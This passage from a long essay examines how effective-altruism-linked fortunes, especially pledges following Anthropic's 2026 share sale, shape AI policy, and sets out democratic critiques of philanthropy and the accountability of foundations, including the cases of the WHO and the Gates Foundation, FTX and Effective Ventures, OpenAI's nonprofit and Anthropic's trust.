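Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, and the company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches each one with up to three of its own.

The value of all this can be calculated from the number of shares. The co-founders together held about 1.69 billion before the sale, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), so their 80% pledge covers about 1.35 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives a figure of 846.8 million shares for the fund. It also cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees' pledges and the company's match were worth $76 billion at $95 a share, which implies 800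 million shares. The total is about three billion shares.

| Share price | Co-founders | Public Benefit Fund | Employees and match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $81 billion | $51 billion | $48 billion | $180 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $112 billion | $70 billion | $66 billion | $249 billion |
| $120 (about the price on 4 December) | $162 billion | $102 billion | $96 billion | $360 billion |

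The rows are rounded separately. The last price is based on a Fortune report that the shares were about 45% above the offer price in early December. The table assumes that everyone keeps their promises, that the co-founders sell none of the pledged shares for themselves, that TechCrunch's estimate is right, and that charities could sell three billion shares without pushing the price down. The last assumption is certainly too generous if the charities sell quickly. Every $10 change in the share price changes the total by $30 billion.

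The money the founders have promised is also the least secure part of this fortune. Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable in its filing for the share sale, and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. Most founders can't sell their shares for up to a year, and many employees must wait until spring. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. So hardly any of this fortune can have affected policy yet.

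The money may not all go to causes that effective altruists favour either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, do not call themselves effective altruists. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that at least one co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children. The company has separately promised $50 million to non-profits around San Francisco and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs.

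Even a small share could matter, though. If the co-founders gave away their 80% evenly over 20 years at the offer price, they would give $5.6 billion a year. If 5% of that went to AI policy, the field would receive $280 million a year, which could make a minor interest of these donors one of its largest sources of money. Both the 20 years and the 5% are invented for illustration.

Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly so that organisations will be ready to make good use of the new donations expected. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in a public discussion in July that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

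### Too close to the companies?

Trump's officials fear that effective altruists will succeed in restraining AI companies. Williams, by contrast, worries that the movement is too close to those companies. The related charge that it would hand the future over to AI refers to the idea that AI systems might be worthy successors to humanity. Williams wants humanists, who would keep people in charge, to lead the opposition instead.

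The ties between effective altruism and AI companies go back to the beginning. Campos and Schiff recount how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to the institute's main donor, Peter Thiel, who then became DeepMind's first investor. Thiel now describes Yudkowsky as one of the Antichrist's legionnaires. In 2017 Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

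Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board. The trust has also recruited from outside the movement. In January Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

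These ties could weaken the movement's criticism in several ways, without any conspiracy. People go easier on friends and on companies they might want to work for. A charity that expects money from the new fortunes would also have a financial reason not to support a treaty that stopped the most advanced AI work. Such a treaty would probably make Anthropic's shares fall sharply, and a fall from $120 to $60 would wipe out $180 billion of the pledges.

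Giving the money away doesn't fully separate the founders from the company. Sataua explains that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters through a special share, and that each can keep a say in it while keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the time of the sale. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. That removes the personal motive, but the non-profit will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

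In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why, after years of studying the risks of AI, he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, but that someone has to do this work well while companies are building it. This is a reasonable defence of one person's choice, but a weaker one for the effective altruism movement as a whole, because if most of the experts take such jobs, few independent ones will be left to judge the companies.

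Tallinn is a good counterexample to Williams. He was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and he still pays for campaigns to restrict AI. Coefficient Giving also encourages staff at the leading companies to leave and start their own safety projects. So Williams seems right that the conflict of interest is serious, but hasn't shown that it has silenced the movement. A clearer test will come if a binding limit on AI gets close to passing and organisations with Anthropic money have to take a side.

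### What the opponents spend

Effective altruists aren't the only people spending money on AI policy. The figures below are not all from the same year, and they cover different kinds of spending.

| Source of money | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Research, training and new organisations |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, 2026 | $40 million | Campaigning for AI safeguards |
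| Leading the Future, 2025 | $125 million raised | Election campaigns against strict AI rules |
| Meta's federal lobbying, 2025 | About $26 million | Lobbying on all subjects |

Opponents of strict technology rules started well ahead on election spending. Leading the Future is a network of political committees whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In its first few months, it raised about three times what Anthropic has given to Public First Action. Meta has also put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees.

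Safety donors have a big advantage in research, but American law limits what they can do with it. Charities can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying, while companies can lobby as much as they like. Companies can also influence governments without spending anything, since politicians worry about jobs and share prices.

A dollar spent on blocking a new law may go further than a dollar spent on passing one, because supporters have to win every vote and then the signature of a president or governor, while opponents need to win only once. The AI industry is divided, however, and Anthropic funds campaigns that other AI investors are paying to defeat.

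### Access, texts and votes

A meeting, a fellowship or a shared employer shows that a donor's grantees had access to officials, but not that the access changed anything. Better evidence would be a passage in a law that first appeared in a grantee's proposal, especially if nobody else was suggesting it. The best evidence would be a politician who voted differently because of the grantee's work.

There are at least two good examples of policy texts that groups funded by this money helped to change. One is President Biden's executive order on AI. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft parts of it, including the requirement that developers report on their most powerful models. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, was also a trustee of Anthropic until that month.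 RAND had advised governments for decades before receiving this money, so officials might have consulted it anyway, but the money paid for more work on AI. The influence didn't last, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The other example is SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic dangers. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* claims that the centre and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted the bill "in all but name". That may well be true, but the sponsorship was public, and outside groups in California often sponsor bills and help to write them.

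From the New World also says that almost everyone outside effective altruism opposed the bill, which is an exaggeration. Prominent scientists and several members of Congress did oppose it, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in AI, supported it, and both houses of the legislature passed it. A non-profit with grants from the movement had helped to write the first version, and the bill's author weakened several parts at Anthropic's suggestion before it passed. Much of the rest of the industry helped to stop the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

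A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode AI was one of its sponsors, so the law looks like a lasting success for groups that safety donors support, and they can fairly claim part of the credit. But the law also followed a report from a panel that Newsom had set up. One of the panel's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, and another was Cuéllar, who joined Anthropic's trust the next year.

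Money linked to effective altruism has clearly affected who studies AI risk and how some important rules are worded. The evidence that it has changed votes is much weaker. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. AI safety groups had campaigned against the proposal, but so had state governments, child-protection groups and some of Trump's own supporters, and the margin was too large for any one group to have decided the vote.

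Fellowships would be easier to test. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are probably more interested in AI already, so comparing them with other offices would exaggerate the fellows' influence. If more offices asked for fellows than a programme could supply, it could assign fellows by lottery and later compare which bills were supported by the offices that got one and the offices that didn't. With about a dozen fellows a year, it would take several years to detect anything but a very large effect.

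## Is large private giving compatible with democracy?

A donor can decide which public problems experts work on without changing any votes. Some political theorists object to that power however well the donor uses it. They mostly write about schools, libraries and health care, but their arguments also apply to people who fund research on controlling AI.

### Foundations as experimenters

Political theorist Rob Reich, who wrote *Just Giving*, thinks big philanthropy needs much more criticism than it gets. He points out in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that the United States had about 200 private foundations in 1930 and nearly 100,000 by 2014. A company that sells bad products loses customers, and a bad politician can lose an election, but nobody can vote Bill Gates out of his foundation. The people who know a foundation best rarely criticise it because they are usually hoping for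 its next grant. A foundation can also last forever and keep following its founder's instructions long after the founder has died.

Taxpayers help pay for private giving. At 2017 tax rates, a rich American who gave $1,000 to a food bank could save about $390 in tax, while a middle-income donor could save at most $150. Reich would give everybody the same tax credit, perhaps 25% of their gifts up to a fixed limit. He accepts that billionaires would still have far more influence than other people.

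Reich defends foundations anyway, because their lack of accountability lets them try things that others can't. Companies need profits soon, and politicians who spend public money on a failed experiment may lose their seats. A foundation can wait decades and survive many failures. If an experiment works, voters can decide whether the government should take it over. Andrew Carnegie helped build more than 1,500 public libraries on condition that towns contributed to their running costs, and the towns kept paying after his grants ended.

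This defence covers only some of what foundations do. It doesn't justify letting them last forever, so Reich suggests a limit of about 100 years. He also cites several insiders who think foundations are too timid to experiment much.

People who aren't rich could also run experiments. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich, suggests taxing philanthropists more and letting anyone compete for the proceeds, with a jury or a lottery choosing who receives awards of $10 million or $50 million. This would be a good way to find ideas that billionaires overlook, but a government could cancel the scheme after one embarrassing failure, which is the problem Reich wants foundations to solve.

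### What should never depend on a gift?

Emma Saunders-Hastings worries less about what donors achieve than about how they change relationships between people. In *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she describes two harms that can occur even when a gift does a lot of good.

One objection is that donors take control of decisions that citizens should share. The Gates Foundation once offered to help American states apply for federal education money if they showed they agreed with its priorities. A private donor was using money to influence public officials, much as campaign donors do, although nobody was taking a bribe.

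The other harm is paternalism, which means trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. Giving a poor person $10 worth of soap because you don't trust them with $10 is paternalistic. Donating vaccines needn't be, since cash can't buy vaccines where none are sold. Saunders-Hastings suggests allowing tax deductions only for gifts that recipients can spend as they like.

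In *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it* (2022), Theodore Lechterman argues that citizens must keep collective control of whatever they need to live as free equals, such as poverty relief, basic education and police protection, rather than let it depend on gifts. He would let private donors fund art, religion and other things people reasonably disagree about, as well as campaign groups, because these groups shouldn't have to rely on the government they criticise.

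In a Law & Liberty article reprinted by the free-market institute AIER, a reviewer objects that generosity can't be tyrannical, because a tyrant gives for selfish reasons. But Lechterman's complaint is about who makes the decision, and a kind donor can still take that decision away from everyone else. He doesn't want to ban gifts to the poor, since he thinks a ban could do more harm than good, but he wants such help to be temporary, until governments can do the job.

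For campaign groups, he proposes giving every citizen an equal voucher to donate. People could buy extra vouchers, but each would cost more than the last, and the groups could accept no other funding. To use invented prices, suppose each voucher is worth $100 to the group that receives it, the first extra one costs $100, and the price rises by $100 with each purchase. Someone who spent $50 million would get about 1,000 vouchers, worth $100,000 to the groups. Someone who spent $1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to direct to AI safety this year, would deliver less than $450,000. Laboratory research might not count as campaigning, but most of the think tanks that donors now support would have to find thousands of ordinary supporters or close.

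The two theorists disagree about how to decide which matters are public and which are private. Lechterman wants principles that say in advance which goods are essential. Saunders-Hastings replies that the people affected have to decide, and that their answer can change. For example, naming a gallery after a donor can be a private matter, but it became a public one in the case of the Sackler family, whose company sold the opioid OxyContin. She also asks why citizens should defer to public institutions that are unfair or undemocratic. Lechterman concedes that donors may have to step in when institutions are like this, but says they should give the people affected a real say and hand control back when they can.

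### The donor who can walk away

Suppose a rich woman pays for a town's only clinic. She is kind, the doctors are excellent, and she has never interfered. But she could close it tomorrow because she was bored or a nurse had annoyed her. The staff will be careful what they say about her, and the patients have health care only as long as she chooses to fund it.

Gwilym David Blunt would say that she holds arbitrary power, which is power over others that she can use at will without answering to them. Blunt's *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power* gives a harsher example. A billionaire offers you a life of luxury if you become his slave, and promises to use his power only for your benefit. Blunt would refuse, because a right that depends on somebody's whim is only a privilege.

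Blunt thinks effective altruists have missed this problem because they ask only whether donors use their power well. After FTX collapsed, leading members of the movement blamed Sam Bankman-Fried's character, but Blunt blames the movement for giving so much unchecked power to anyone who seemed to mean well. Existential risk makes this worse, in his view, because dictators also use emergencies to justify removing limits on their power.

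The comparison with slavery goes too far, because a slave can't leave, while a charity can turn down a grant or look for another donor. But the comparison fits the clinic's patients better than its staff, since the patients never agreed to the arrangement and have nowhere else to go. Blunt says we should limit such power even if that makes it less effective. He doesn't say how much less, which matters a great deal if the money pays for vaccines.

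In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary argues that effective altruism attracts rich backers because it does not challenge the economic system that made them rich, even where that system causes the suffering they pay to relieve. Donors can then see themselves as saviours rather than as part of the problem. Effective altruists reply that they could fund movements for social change if the evidence supported it. Crary thinks they would miss the point of such movements, because their method is to measure wellbeing from a distance, without considering the history that explains an injustice.

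This criticism is hard to test, but it doesn't fit donors such as Jaan Tallinn, who pays to restrict the industry he invested in. Crary's argument is also in tension with those of Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman. Lechterman describes a dilemma for effective altruists, who can either try to change a poor country's political institutions or only relieve the harm those institutions do. Crary would say that donors who only relieve harm are protecting the system, but those who try to change the institutions are using private money to influence other people's governments, which is what Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman fear.

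### The Gates Foundation and the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the best test of these arguments, because it is a global authority that relies heavily on a private donor. The Gates Foundation gave it $5.5 billion in 640 grants between 2000 and 2024, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. From 2010 to 2023 the foundation provided 9.5% of the WHO's revenue, second only to the United States.

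Dues from member states supplied 75% of the WHO's revenue in the early 1970s. About 90% now comes from voluntary contributions, and donors earmark roughly 90% of those for particular projects. On these figures, the WHO can freely allocate only about 19% of its money (the 10% that isn't voluntary, plus the unearmarked tenth of the rest).

An earmark matters much less if the recipient has plenty of other money. Suppose a health ministry plans to spend $10 million on vaccines and $10 million on clinics, and a donor gives it another $10 million for vaccines. The ministry can move its own vaccine money to clinics, and the donor will in effect have paid for clinics. The WHO has little money it can move this way, so its donors largely decide what it does. Margaret Chan, who then led the WHO, said in 2014 that its budget was "driven by what I call donor interests", according to Gigafact's *Is the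 Gates Foundation the largest non-government funder* (2020).

Almost 60% of the foundation's grants to the WHO went to polio, while only 0.7% went to strengthening health systems and 0.2% to water and sanitation, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*. In some areas no one else made up the difference, leaving what the researchers call "pockets of poverty" in the WHO's budget. They put most of the blame on member states, which have failed for four decades to raise their dues enough.

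WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) shows that governments also earmark their gifts. The last column gives the money in the two "core" accounts, which WHO can spend more flexibly.

| Contributor, 2024 | Voluntary contribution | Share of all such money | Part that is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $447 million | 15.7% | None |
| Gates Foundation | $321 million | 11.2% | None |
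| Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | $258 million | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| United Kingdom | $240 million | 8.4% | 79% |
| Germany | $161 million | 5.6% | 20% |

The foundation was therefore no stricter than the American government. The foundation also has indirect influence through Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries and had received $4 billion from it by 2020.

The results have been impressive. Gavi has helped to vaccinate more than a billion children. Two of the three strains of wild polio are gone, the number of cases has fallen by 99%, and about 20 million people have escaped paralysis, according to *Polio‐philanthropy in Africa*. The foundation can't take all the credit for the progress against polio. Governments, the charity Rotary International and others were already working on it, and cases had fallen from about 350,000 a year in 1988 to under 3,000 by 2000, before the foundation became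 a major funder.

The WHO's member states set the goal themselves, voting in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, as *Immunization Against Poliomyelitis and the Challenges to Worldwide Poliomyelitis Eradication* recounts. The foundation joined later, but its money may have sustained the goal when others would have settled for less. Donald Henderson, a leader of the campaign that wiped out smallpox, thought polio eradication had become a "movement" that nobody could judge objectively, as the news column *Agencies* reported in 2011. He preferred cheaper, permanent control through regular vaccination.

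In January 2025 a government donor, the United States, announced that it would leave the WHO. This left a gap of about $600 million by the end of the year, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and expected its staff to shrink from 9,401 to 7,360 by June 2026. In April 2026, UN News (2026) reported that the WHO had missed about half of its targets for planned work, partly because of the financial pressure.

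The US withdrawal from the WHO made the Gates Foundation its largest single funder, according to Swissinfo. Pharmaceutical Technology predicted that China would become the largest. China has promised an extra $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, well below what the foundation gave in 2024, though China also pays membership dues.

WHO's member states have begun to reduce their reliance on donors. In May 2025 they raised their dues by 20%, for the second time in two years, according to a WHO news release (2025). They aim to cover half of the core budget with dues by 2030–31, up from 16% in 2020–21. The foundation told CIDRAP that it wants its share to shrink as governments pay more. Devex's *Money Matters* reports that the foundation plans to double its spending over the next two decades and then close in 2045.

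The case supports Blunt's warning about dependence, but not the idea that private donors are especially unreliable. The foundation has given twenty years' notice, while the United States froze much of its foreign aid almost at once. Unlike American voters, a patient in Malawi can't punish the president for that, so an elected government can hold arbitrary power over foreigners just as a billionaire can.

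### In defence of private giving

Defenders of philanthropy can argue that governments answer to their own living citizens, so they tend to neglect foreigners and people who haven't been born yet. If a billionaire doesn't pay for a vaccine that only poor countries need, perhaps no democratic government will. Critics are right that the Gates Foundation neglects non-communicable diseases, which received under 2% of its health spending in 2019. But that was still about 10% of the money for these diseases in poorer countries, more than came from any other funder reviewed in *An analysis of policy and funding priorities of global actors*.

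Refusing the money can also harm people. After the United States and other governments cut their funding in 2025, 2,038 health facilities in crisis zones suspended their work, and 53.3 million people had less access to care. A health minister who turned down a large grant on principle could do similar damage. This is a reason to accept the grant, but it does not justify letting the donor set priorities forever. Lechterman and Saunders-Hastings could agree that a government should take the vaccines now and build up its own budget so that it can refuse such gifts later.

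In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander defends donors with a parody that turns Reich's complaints against Reich's own profession, calling academic books an "unaccountable, nontransparent, and perpetual exercise of power". The parody has a serious point, since free societies are full of influence that nobody voted for. But readers can safely ignore a book, whereas a clinic may have to close if it ignores its main donor.

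Donors can also check one another. If one foundation has a foolish idea about schools, others can fund its critics. This works well with many donors of similar size, and badly when one dominates. The Gates Foundation provided 56.5% of the WHO's polio money in 2022 and 2023, and Coefficient Giving provides about the same share of spending on AI safety.

A dominant donor may also fund its potential critics. Gates has supported news organisations from NPR to Al Jazeera, according to Undark (2025), whose publisher is part of a university he has funded. British organisations have received more than $3.5 billion from his foundation, much of it for leading universities, according to *The Gates Foundation’s network diplomacy in European donor countries*. This funding gives many of the people best able to judge the foundation a reason to hold back criticism, though it doesn't prove that anyone has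 done so.

### A donor who pays for technology governance

Suppose a billionaire who made a fortune from AI shares wants the world to control AI safely. The donor could make yearly grants to researchers who design treaties, endow a permanent institute and fix its purpose, or pay for half the inspectors at a new international agency. None of the five theorists discusses such a case, so the verdicts below are inferred from their general arguments.

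| | Yearly research grants | Permanent institute | Agency inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reich | Good, if researchers test rival ideas in public | Should close within about 100 years | Only as a trial that governments then take over |
| Saunders-Hastings | Better if the grants have no conditions | The donor's wishes would bind people who never agreed to them | Gives the donor leverage over public officials |
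| Lechterman | Acceptable, but gives the rich too much say | Acceptable within limits | Wrong, except as a stopgap |
| Blunt | Wrong if the donor can stop at will | Better, if the donor gives up control | Worst, since everyone's safety would depend on the donor |
| Crary | Depends on whether the research challenges AI companies | The same doubt, made permanent | Private power with no public answerability |

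The theorists disagree most about the institute. An irrevocable gift removes the threat of withdrawal, which is Blunt's main concern, but it also fixes one person's views for generations. This worries Lechterman less than Reich, because he thinks the living can learn from having to consider the wishes of the dead. Unconditional grants have the opposite problem, because researchers can spend the money as they like but will still worry about next year's funding.

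Reich's defence is also weaker here than it was for libraries. A town can try a library and close it if nobody comes, but the world can't try several AI treaties at once and keep the best. Donors can still pay to test parts of a treaty, such as whether inspectors can tell what a chip is doing. They can also fund people who think centralised governance is a mistake.

A donor could meet many of these objections by committing funds several years ahead, attaching few conditions and supporting groups that disagree, though Crary would still question the fortune itself. Donors should leave the funding of inspectors to governments. An inspectorate is similar to police protection, which Lechterman thinks should never depend on gifts. An agency as short of unrestricted funds as the WHO would also struggle to investigate a company whose shareholders paid the agency's staff.

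A nuclear fuel reserve is a real case that falls between research and inspection. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million, through a non-profit called the Nuclear Threat Initiative, towards a reserve of reactor fuel under the International Atomic Energy Agency. The reserve would give countries less reason to enrich uranium themselves. Buffett made the gift conditional on governments adding $100 million, which they did, and the agency's board approved the plan in 2010. Reich could compare the gift to Carnegie's libraries, and Blunt would have little to fear from a single payment that Buffett couldn't take back. Saunders-Hastings could object that a rich man had used a conditional gift to steer governments, as the Gates Foundation did with American schools. But the final decision belonged to governments, which had four years to debate the idea and could have said no.

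## How are philanthropic and advisory bodies held to account?

Few grants need the consent of governments, as Warren Buffett's did, so the public relies on regulators, courts and published records to keep donors and their advisers honest. Five questions help to show how strong these checks are for a particular body:

- Who appoints its board, and who can remove them?
- Who can investigate it or take it to court?
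- What does it have to publish?
- What happens when a decision affects a board member's own interests?
- Does anyone outside check whether its work succeeds?

Accountability requires both disclosure and enforcement. A regulator will probably miss an undisclosed conflict of interest, and disclosure achieves little if nobody can act on it.

### What the law requires of American foundations

Most American foundations choose their own board members, and a founder can stay on the board for life. The main limits on these foundations come from federal tax law.

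A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person, family or company, has to pay out about 5% of the value of its investments each year. Grants and the reasonable costs of making them count towards this. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, rising to 100% if it still doesn't pay out the missing amount. The rule stops donors from taking a tax deduction and then leaving the money untouched, but it doesn't make foundations close. A foundation that earns 7% a year and pays out 5% will double in about 35 years.

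The law also bans self-dealing. A foundation can't buy property from its founders, managers, major donors or their families, sell property to them or lend them money, even on fair terms. It can pay them a reasonable salary for real work. The ban is meant to keep insiders from enriching themselves, so it doesn't stop a grantmaker from funding a friend's institute.

Private foundations can't pay for lobbying, but they can give general support to a public charity that lobbies. That charity can opt for fixed limits, which let it spend a share of its budget on lobbying, up to a maximum of $1 million a year for charities that spend at least $17 million in total. A study can take a side without counting as lobbying if it presents the facts fully and fairly and doesn't urge readers to press legislators for a particular vote. A think tank can therefore use foundation money to publish a detailed case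 for an AI treaty.

Every private foundation must publish a tax return that lists its grants, directors and largest contributors. Ordinary charities publish returns too, but they can keep donors' names private. A grant made in January 2025 might not appear in a published return until November 2026, by which time a bill the grantee worked on could already be law. Donors can also avoid the foundation rules altogether by giving through an ordinary company, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan have done.

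The Internal Revenue Service audits well under 1% of charities' returns each year. State attorneys general can do more, because they can sue to recover money, remove directors or close a charity. New York's attorney general sued Donald Trump's foundation in 2018 for serving his business and his election campaign. The foundation closed, and a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million.

Members of the public usually can't bring a case like that. Most attorneys general are elected politicians, so they answer to voters but also have a reason to go after unpopular charities. Officials who call effective altruism a dangerous ideology might be tempted to investigate its charities as a punishment.

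### What the Charity Commission can do

England and Wales have no 5% rule. Charities there can campaign for a change in the law if it would further their charitable purpose, but can't support a political party. The Charity Commission publishes charities' accounts and trustees' names. If it opens a formal inquiry, it can demand documents, freeze bank accounts, suspend or remove trustees and put a temporary manager in charge. Trustees can challenge many of these decisions at a tribunal. Someone with a particular interest in a charity can go to court, but normally needs the Commission's permission.

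These are strong powers, but the Commission uses them to check that trustees obey the law and look after the charity's money. It doesn't rule on whether they have chosen good causes. American tax law doesn't provide for such a ruling either, and neither system requires anyone to find out whether a grant worked.

### The FTX Future Fund and Effective Ventures

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues. It planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, that year. By September it had committed about $160 million. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's whole team resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid.

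William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the fund. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, and roughly $7 million more for fellowships, prizes and similar programmes at these and other bodies with ties to MacAskill. That makes about $36 million, more than a fifth of the September total.

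The Centre for Effective Altruism was then part of an umbrella charity that now calls itself Effective Ventures. MacAskill was a trustee of its British arm, and so was Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation. So people who worked for the donor also helped to govern a charity that received the donor's money.

The British charity reported the collapse to the regulator on 19 November. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the other trustees then excluded the two from discussions about FTX. They set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity had received from FTX, and checked with the National Crime Agency that handling the money wouldn't expose them to money-laundering charges. The charity later returned $4.2 million to the bankrupt company. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* puts its FTX donations at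 $26.8 million, but that figure combines the British and American arms.

The inquiry took 17 months. The Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse, and found no evidence that anyone had acted against the charity's interests. But it was often unclear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. New trustees didn't have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before the collapse. The charity provided no formal training on conflicts, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

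Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed a report that had "found no wrongdoing", which is a fair description but makes the result sound better than it was. The charity had been handling millions of pounds from a donor who employed one of its trustees, and for most of that time it had no proper way to find out about such links, so it was partly luck that they did it no harm.

The inquiry also didn't examine whether the movement should have trusted Bankman-Fried. In March 2023 Time magazine reported that several people had warned leading effective altruists about him from 2018 onwards, after a group of colleagues quit his trading firm, Alameda Research. They described him as dishonest and careless with money, but they didn't accuse him of stealing from customers, and FTX didn't exist until 2019. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known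 of the fraud. Effective Ventures released that conclusion but not the full report.

Cremer had seen some of these weaknesses by 2021, when she called for whistleblower protection, more varied funding and open decisions about grants in a post about the reception of *Democratising Risk*. After the collapse, she argued in a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, that people who studied threats to humanity had overlooked the danger of concentrating so much money and trust in a few hands.

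Defenders replied that professional investors had missed the fraud too. Sequoia Capital, for example, lost more than $200 million on FTX. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a philosopher should have spotted the missing money, but it doesn't really answer Cremer. People could see that Bankman-Fried's fortune depended on a volatile industry, and that trustees shouldn't work for a major donor, without suspecting him of a crime. An ordinary rule against trustees working for a major donor would have applied even if he had been honest.

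The charity has since strengthened its finance and legal teams and replaced the trustees connected with FTX. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, its own account of the reforms, doesn't try to cover everything the movement learned from the scandal. In 2023 Effective Ventures also decided to turn projects such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours into separate organisations. With separate boards, one bad trustee can do less damage. The new organisations still have much the same donors, though, so a funding crisis could hit them all at once.

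### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors, but the charity's board kept full control of it. The directors had a duty to make sure AGI benefited humanity, whatever that cost the investors, and most of the directors owned no shares in the company.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Neither staff nor investors could legally overrule the decision. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, and Altman returned four days later. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

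Two of the directors who left had links to effective altruism. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures when FTX collapsed, and Helen Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. The other two directors who voted to dismiss Altman had no such links, so the dismissal was not simply a conflict between the movement and the company.

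OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman but could not keep the business running without him. It never gave the staff a detailed explanation, which made it hard for anyone to support the board. An outside review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and OpenAI published only a summary of its findings.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left its parent charity with shares in the company but no control over it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to stop this. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

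The restructuring went through that October. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct, as well as profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest.

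The two attorneys general allowed this on several conditions. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to how it is governed.

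These are real gains, and it took public officials to get them, but the overlap between the two boards remains a weakness. When the deal closed, every director of the foundation except the chair of the safety committee was also a director of the company. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, so most can still serve on both. The Charity Commission worried about two trustees who also worked with a donor, and here the overlap is part of the design. Directors who have approved a product launch for the company are unlikely to stop it when they meet as directors of the foundation.

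Donors have much less legal power than attorneys general. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, sued to hold it to its original mission. In March 2025 a judge refused to block the restructuring, partly because it was far from clear whether his gifts had come with terms that a court could enforce. Someone who never gave OpenAI anything would have almost no chance of holding it to its mission in court.

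### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. It has a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

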